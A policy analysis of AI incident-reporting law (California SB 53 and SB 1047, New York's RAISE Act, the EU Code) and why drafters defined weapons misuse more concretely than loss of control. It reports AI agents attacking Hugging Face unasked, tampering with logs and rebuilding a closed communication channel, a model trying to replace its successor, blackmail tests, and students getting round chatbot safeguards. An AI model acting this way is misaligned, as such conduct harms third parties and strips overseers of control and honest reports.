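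Bonta's complaint against OpenAI shows how often incidents may fall outside the law. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK cautions that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the complaint describes them as losses of control, which is the phrase in SB 53. If that description is right, the injury requirement may be the only reason most of them are not among the events that developers are expected to report under SB 53 as a loss of control.

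Under the EU Code, a serious cybersecurity breach can require a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI might argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers its unreleased model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and OpenAI confirmed in its report that agents using it ran code on Hugging Face's systems and read private data. The Commission would have some basis for examining the incident even if the exemption covered the unreleased model.

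### What officials and legislators said

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't explain why an attack by hundreds of unsupervised agents should be treated like an ordinary security breach.

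The testimony also doesn't settle the question of deception. Snow spoke on 10 August, and OpenAI and the outside researchers didn't publish their reports until 26 August, so he may not have known about the attempts to tamper with logs. A careful official could have reached a different answer after reading those reports.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies' models had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators may therefore have expected the reporting rules to matter only later, once models became more dangerous. If so, the thresholds were a poor way to detect that change, because an agent can show new abilities without injuring anybody.

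Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover several other incidents, including those at Anthropic, unauthorised access to outside systems by Meta's models, and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May. Developers may have had good reasons to disclose these incidents voluntarily, but the state could not rely on them to do so.

Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about reporting, though not about critical harm, since the damage was far below $500 million. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI discovered the takeover of the internal service on 5 July. If that takeover was reportable, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

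SB 1047 might still not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have argued that the events of 5 July did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and an official who received a report might not have realised how serious the events were. OpenAI's own incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. But a report would at least have given somebody outside the company a reason to ask whether it was safe to restart the tests.

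Nathan Calvin also argued that SB 1047 would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, called Newsom's veto a mistake. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

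### Proposals to change the reporting rules

In August OpenAI itself proposed amending SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Engadget quotes the company's definition, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would avoid two problems with the present list, because it doesn't require an injury and expressly includes evaluations. It would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

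But OpenAI's wording also has gaps. It would not cover the espionage campaign, because Anthropic had already released the model that the hackers used. If an agent took over its developer's own computers, the wording would treat this as a serious incident only if the agent also threatened someone else's information, although OpenAI separately asked for better protection of internal controls. A duty to monitor also does not include a duty to report, so legislators would have to add a reporting duty if they wanted the state to learn what the monitoring found.

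The recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would widen incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require large developers to show that they can shut down their models, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

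The wider list matters more than the shorter deadline. If the attack on Hugging Face was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI had no duty to report it under either a 48-hour or a 15-day deadline. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents a power to order an emergency shutdown as one of the main proposals. That power has the same weakness. OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they had done, and the state can't order a company to stop an attack that neither of them knows about.

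Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly concluded in November that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A simple way would be to require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to systems outside its test environment, with exceptions for trivial cases. Developers would have to report more events that turned out to be harmless, but officials could see a pattern before anybody was hurt.

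California's legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

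## Was misuse drafted more concretely than misalignment, and why?

The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits SB 53's wording on unattended cyberattacks, but lawyers could argue at length about whether the AI agents evaded OpenAI's control. If a model had helped a terrorist make a nerve agent, hardly anyone would dispute which clause applied.

Drafters described weapons more concretely than loss of control, though the gap is much smaller in the EU Code than in SB 53. None appears to have explained the difference publicly, so any account of their reasons has to rely on drafts, committee papers and the public debate.

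### Comparing the clauses

A clause is concrete if two people who have never met would usually apply it to the same cases. Four questions help to measure this:

- Does the clause name an act?
- Does it name the object of the act, such as a weapon or a power grid?
- Does it set a standard for how much the model must contribute, or how independently it must behave?
- Could an outside expert check, from tests or records, whether the description fits?

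In the table, "yes" earns one point, "partly" half a point and "no" nothing. Harm thresholds and general rules on causation don't count.

| Clause | Act | Object | Standard | Outside check | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, weapons | Yes: creation or use | Yes: a CBRN weapon | No | Yes | 3 |
| SB 1047, cyberattack | Yes: attacking, or giving instructions | Yes: critical infrastructure | Partly: "precise" | Partly | 3 |
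| SB 1047, autonomous conduct | Partly: a wide class of crimes | Partly: people or property | Partly: "limited" oversight | Partly | 2 |
| RAISE Act of June 2025, weapons | Yes: creation or use | Yes: a CBRN weapon | No | Yes | 3 |
| RAISE Act of June 2025, autonomous conduct | Partly: a wide class of crimes | No | Partly: "no meaningful" intervention | Partly | 1½ |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, weapons | Yes: help with creation or release | Yes: a CBRN weapon | Partly: "expert-level" | Yes | 3½ |
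| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, autonomous conduct | Yes: a cyberattack or one of four crimes | Partly: implied by each crime | Partly: "no meaningful" oversight | Partly | 2½ |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, evasion | Partly: "evading" | Partly: "control" | No | No, until someone decides what evasion means | 1 |
| EU Code, weapons | Yes: enabling attacks or accidents | Yes: CBRN weapons or materials | Partly: "significantly" | Yes | 3½ |
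| EU Code, loss of control | Partly: a result and its possible causes | Yes: a model | Partly: "reliably" | Partly | 2½ |

The weapons clause scores higher than the clauses on autonomous conduct and control in every text, though some of the points are debatable. For example, if a model explained to a chemistry student why his reaction keeps failing, two specialists might disagree about whether this was "expert-level" help, because a professor could have told him, but so could a good laboratory technician. If SB 53's weapons clause lost half a point for that doubt, it would still score 3, against 2½ for autonomous conduct and 1 for evasion.

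SB 1047 fits the pattern even though its autonomous-conduct clause has more elements than its weapons clause, because almost every added element raises a new question. The weapons clause requires only a weapon, its creation or use, and mass casualties. The autonomous-conduct clause requires limited oversight, a certain kind of harm, a crime and a guilty state of mind, and it also covers soliciting and aiding crimes.

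The bill's cyberattack clause is a better counterexample, because it scores as well as the weapons clause and covers attacks by a model as well as by a hacker. California's drafters could therefore write fairly concretely about what a model does when the target was familiar, but they had more trouble when control over the model was at stake.

The EU's two entries are about equally detailed, and their scores differ by only one point. The loss-of-control entry loses points mainly because "reliably" is hard to measure.

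A dollar threshold can also make a clause look more concrete than it is. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, objected to the bill's $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes its warning that the threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". The institute wanted to remove the figure and to count property damage from CBRN weapons too, but legislators did neither. The institute was right about testing, because an engineer can test whether a model is able to attack a power grid but not whether the attack would cause $400 million or $600 million in damage.

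### Words that lawyers already had

Lawyers already had terms for weapons but almost none for loss of control. If this was the main reason misuse was drafted more concretely than misalignment, clauses should be concrete wherever drafters could borrow an existing term, whether a person or a model does the harm.

The American texts fit this prediction well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has defined chemical weapons since the 1990s, and California's Penal Code already has crimes involving weapons of mass destruction. SB 1047 and SB 53 don't refer to those definitions, but a court could still consult them. For autonomous conduct, drafters borrowed ordinary crimes and adapted them by imagining a human in the model's place, and these clauses score in the middle. Drafters had little to borrow for evasion, because existing law covers people who evade taxes or the police but not a program that evades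 the company running it.

One phrase in SB 53 suggests that drafters also borrowed from researchers when they could. In June 2025, Newsom's expert working group warned that capable systems may learn to deceive, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms". By 8 July, Wiener's draft required developers to assess the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The drafters probably took the phrase from the working group's report, though the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both passages without connecting them.

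However, the lack of a legal vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. SB 1047 included a duty to be able to switch models off, and it defined "full shutdown" in some detail for that purpose. A drafter could have used that definition in a clause about a model that prevents its own shutdown. Such a clause would have been narrower than "evading the control" but much easier to apply.

The EU drafters had no older legal term either, but still wrote a fuller entry. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, so at least some of the drafters knew terms such as "self-replication" and "power-seeking". This suggests that their background mattered, although the chairs have not given it as the reason. The lack of legal vocabulary made a precise clause harder for legislators to write, but researchers could have supplied some of the missing terms.

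### The evidence for each danger

Another explanation is that legislators had better evidence about weapons. They would then have known more about what to describe.

In July 2025 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training asked chatbots for help with pandemic pathogens. Within an hour the students had got round the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The chatbots also explained how to make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. The staff also cited researchers who changed a drug-design system in 2022 to reward toxicity. In six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents.

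These findings are alarming, but neither is strong evidence that a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. The students found instructions but did not have to carry them out in a laboratory. The chemists used a system designed for drug discovery, not a general-purpose chatbot. The staff themselves wrote that models might enable untrained people to make biological weapons "at least in theory".

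Their evidence on loss of control also had published sources. The attempt to hire a person to solve a puzzle comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, and the blackmail experiment comes from Anthropic's report on Claude 4. A research paper by Meinke and colleagues describes the model that tried to replace its successor's code with its own. The main weakness is that these behaviours appeared in tests, some of which researchers had designed to tempt the model. The tests are therefore good evidence that a model can behave this way, but much poorer evidence of how often it will.

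The staff put large-scale harm by "malicious actors" and "loss of human control over AI" in the same group of less-established risks. But they added that experts disagreed considerably about rogue AI, partly because the evidence, though growing, was limited. They gave no similar warning about weapons.

The weapons clause also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, for which the staff offered no evidence, although their analysis does discuss biological and chemical ones. Drafters seem to have adopted the familiar phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" whole. This fits an explanation based on vocabulary better than one based on evidence.

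In 2024 the evidence for every kind of catastrophe was thin. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Its staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm of any kind. Courthouse News reports a similar view from Esvelt, a biosecurity expert, who said models still made mistakes that would mislead someone trying to build a weapon. He thought the danger might become real in two to five years. SB 1047's weapons clause was concrete even though the danger was still mostly a forecast.

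### The marginal-risk test

Newsom's working group wanted policymakers to judge the evidence by marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what earlier technology already posed. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group.

Suppose 3 in 100 students could make a toxin with a search engine and 8 in 100 could make it with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is the difference, 5 in 100. If 3 in 100 could also make it with the chatbot, the marginal risk would be zero, even if the chatbot's answers looked frightening.

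The test works well for weapons because it gives drafters a baseline. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it this way when they noted that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a model could guide the user through making a new one. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" expresses a similar comparison. SB 1047 had excluded harm from public information but had no such standard for the quality of the help. The new phrase was in Wiener's draft within weeks of the working group's report, which may have prompted it, though the staff don't attribute it to the report.

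Loss of control has no comparable baseline. A search engine doesn't evade oversight by the company that runs it, so nearly all of the danger is new. The working group similarly called the risks of deceptive AI "unique to AI compared to other technologies". The test therefore gives legislators a reason to include evasion but doesn't help them describe it.

When the staff applied the marginal-risk test to evasion, they wrote only that models might evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated this reasoning in September, after legislators rewrote much of the bill. The test probably widened the gap in drafting, whether or not anyone intended it, because it led to a clearer standard for weapons and left the wording on evasion unchanged.

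### Charges of science fiction

Supporters of SB 1047 also had a political reason to talk about weapons. In spring 2024 the Chamber of Progress said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" and that fears of models spinning out of control had "no basis in reality".

The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that leading scientists and the industry's own executives had publicly warned of such dangers. They cited the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody serious was worried, but a weaker one to a request for evidence, since signing a statement doesn't show how a model will behave.

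If politics explains the gap, we would expect supporters to have stressed hackers and terrorists in public and played down rogue models, and many did. The same Senate staff described the bill's "central focus" as the harm powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors", although the bill already had a clause on autonomous crime. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that Kagan, another defender of the bill, justified regulating models by pointing out that a law against terrorism doesn't stop a terrorist organisation from using a model.

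Wiener's own examples were less one-sided. "We can all visualize these harms," he told Courthouse News, and he mentioned shutting down the power grid and the banking system. A hacker or a model acting alone could do either. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), he spoke only of testing for "huge, catastrophic harm", after the host suggested biological warfare and mass casualties.

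News coverage simplified the bill further. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) described it as a response to people using AI for "nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A Brookings article about misrepresentations of the bill also gave only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as examples of the harms it covered. Many readers would not have learned that the bill covered crimes by a model.

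All of this supports a political explanation for how people talked about the bill, but less so for how it was drafted. Wiener kept the autonomous-conduct clause in every version of SB 1047, and in 2025 he listed evasion separately in the definition. If he had wanted to avoid the charge of science fiction, he would more likely have dropped both. Vague wording would also have been a poor defence, because opponents could read whatever they liked into it.

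Political pressure may even have made SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause more concrete. The clause got its short list of crimes while legislators were narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents.

### The findings and the warning of extinction

In SB 1047's opening findings, which give the reasons for the bill, the California Legislature warned that AI might "be used to create novel threats." It named weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, but not loss of control.

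The sentence opens with "If not properly subject to human controls". This might refer to a model that people can no longer stop, but "human controls" could just as well mean laws and company rules. The verb "used" also points to a person using a tool. On their own, the findings suggest that misuse was the main worry.

The June 2024 committee analysis gives the opposite impression. It opens with a letter from AI company employees, who warned that loss of control could result in "human extinction", and the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated those words when they praised the amended bill.

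California's courts sometimes consult committee analyses to work out what a law was meant to do. The committee's staff wrote this one for members who were about to vote, and much of it came from supporters and opponents. So it is good evidence of what legislators read, but weaker evidence of why Wiener or anyone else chose a particular word.

The committee rewrote most of the definition of critical harm that month but did not add a clause on loss of control. The staff had raised human extinction on their first page, so they are unlikely to have left loss of control out because they thought it was a fantasy or were afraid to mention it.

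The drafters may have seen loss of control as a way for a disaster to happen rather than a separate kind of disaster. Thousands of deaths caused by an escaped model would already count if the model had committed a serious felony or the harm was grave enough for the catch-all. New York's legislators made a similar choice in 2025. SB 53 then defined catastrophe by listing what a model does in an incident, and evasion fits easily into such a list.

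This explanation is an inference, and SB 1047's definition weakens it. The definition already described disasters partly by their causes, such as a cyberattack or an unsupervised crime, so the committee could have added "a model that resists shutdown" without changing the structure. But unlike explanations based on politics or evidence, this one accounts for why people who took loss of control so seriously did not give it a clause.

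### The veto and the working group

Newsom's veto message of September 2024 could have kept loss of control out of the next bill. He wrote that any solution should be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and that regulation by California alone "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Researchers had mostly studied loss of control in artificial tests, so it seemed at risk of failing that standard.

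But he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". He also wanted the law to consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in high-risk settings. In the long passages that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, he did not ask legislators to remove autonomous crime or to define it better.

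Newsom mentioned some research he wanted policymakers to follow. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance on national security risks, and California's agencies were studying threats to critical infrastructure. Both are closer to weapons and cyberattacks than to a model that resists its developer. A drafter who wanted Newsom's signature therefore had a reason to make the weapons and cyberattack clauses look well grounded.

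The working group that he set up after the veto had the opposite effect, making it much harder to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy of SB 1047's sponsors. Wiener's statement in support of SB 53 quotes the group's report on growing evidence of severe harm from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". One of the group's leaders, Li, had been among SB 1047's best-known critics and, according to Brookings, had claimed that the bill's shutdown duty would kill open-source AI.

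So the veto may have made it easier to include evasion in SB 53. The record doesn't prove this, because Wiener hasn't said he added the clause for that reason. But the order of events fits this explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the veto scared drafters away from addressing loss of control.

### What companies had already measured

Drafters might also have written more concretely about weapons because companies had already developed tests for those dangers. If so, the clauses should resemble the companies' own standards.

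Public promises gave priority to misuse. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The fact sheet reprinted by the Senate Judiciary Committee gives biosecurity and cybersecurity risks as examples of what the testing would guard against. Two months earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the US Senate that outside experts examined GPT-4 for false information, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons.

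The tests were more varied than these lists. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes the experiment in which the model tried to hire a person, so a leading company was looking at autonomous behaviour before SB 1047 existed. But there was no agreed way to turn such behaviour into a pass or a fail.

By 2025 companies had thresholds for misuse that committee staff could quote. Google had an early warning level for models that might soon help with major cyberattacks, and its full threshold involved cutting an attacker's costs or resources by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection valued such thresholds because outside experts could test a model against them, but it offered no similar example for loss of control.

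SB 53's weapons clause resembles these thresholds without copying them. OpenAI asked how much a model helps beginners, while the clause concerns the quality of the help. A patient explanation of basic laboratory technique might help a beginner a great deal without being "expert-level". The companies' work probably made it easier for legislators to believe that a weapons standard could be measured, but there is no sign that they took the wording from a company.

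This also helps explain why vague wording can last. If a law doesn't define evasion, companies have less reason to agree on a test for it, and without a test legislators have little to put into the next law. The EU Code interrupts this cycle by requiring each signatory to define measurable tiers for loss of control as well as for weapons.

### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Legislators sometimes keep a term broad because they expect the world to change. If that is why they left "evasion" broad, they should have defended the wording, or at least arranged to review it.

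The one clear statement of this kind about SB 1047 concerns a different provision, the original requirement that developers follow "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and official standards. The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee called the open-ended definition "intentional", because Wiener thought it was too early to specify all the right guidelines. They also warned that the language was arguably too vague, and that developers and prosecutors needed concrete benchmarks. The drafters were therefore willing to use open wording even though they knew its drawbacks.

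SB 1047's catch-all for other "grave harms" was plainly deliberate as well, but it applied to every kind of danger. For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection praised flexibility in deciding which developers and models the law should cover. The law's yearly review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, though including it would have made sense if legislators had left the meaning of evasion open in order to learn from experience.

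In the interview *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*, Wiener said that SB 53's exclusive focus on extreme harms grew out of conversations with people who work in AI, and that other bills deal with problems such as deepfakes and discrimination. That doesn't explain why one catastrophe is described more clearly than another. After the veto of SB 1047, Nathan Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, referred only to "catastrophic threats" in general, according to the California Senate. Bores does not appear to have explained the difference in New York's wording either.

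The evidence that drafters were general on purpose is stronger in the EU, where the chairs chose to leave acceptance criteria to the companies. But they did so for both weapons and loss of control, so this can't explain why the two entries differ. There is more reason to think that SB 53's drafters lacked a good definition of evasion than that they had one and chose not to use it.

### Does the evidence gap still hold?

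The evidence available to legislators has changed since 2025. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The trial makes the kind of comparison that the marginal-risk test calls for, and its result is somewhat reassuring. But the percentages fit about four successes in one group and five in the other, which is too few to rule out that the models helped somewhat or slightly hindered participants. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which companies have since surpassed. It tested only beginners, whereas SB 53's weapons clause covers help for anyone, including a trained biologist stuck on one difficult step.

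The trial by Hong and colleagues undermines a simple contrast between solid evidence on weapons and speculation about loss of control. The MIT students had shown that chatbots could give novices instructions, but when Hong and colleagues tested whether AI help made novices more successful in the lab, they found no clear benefit.

Over the same period, the evidence about autonomous conduct moved from experiments to incidents with real victims, including Hugging Face in July 2026 and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. These incidents show that an agent can attack a real company without being asked to, which people previously had to infer from staged tests.

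These incidents are limited evidence too. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly, and nobody is known to have been hurt. People have also broken into companies for decades without AI, so the damage alone is weak evidence of marginal risk. These attacks were new in that no person chose the target. The incidents are strong evidence that models can carry out unwanted attacks, but they fall far short of showing that models will kill more than 50 people.

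Researchers have a controlled comparison for weapons but no known catastrophe. Loss of control has already produced real incidents, though there is no good estimate of how likely a much worse one is. The July agents, for example, rebuilt a communication channel that OpenAI had closed, and a drafter in 2025 had no example of that kind from outside a staged experiment. Neither record is clearly stronger, so the evidence no longer gives legislators a good reason to define one danger and leave the other undefined.
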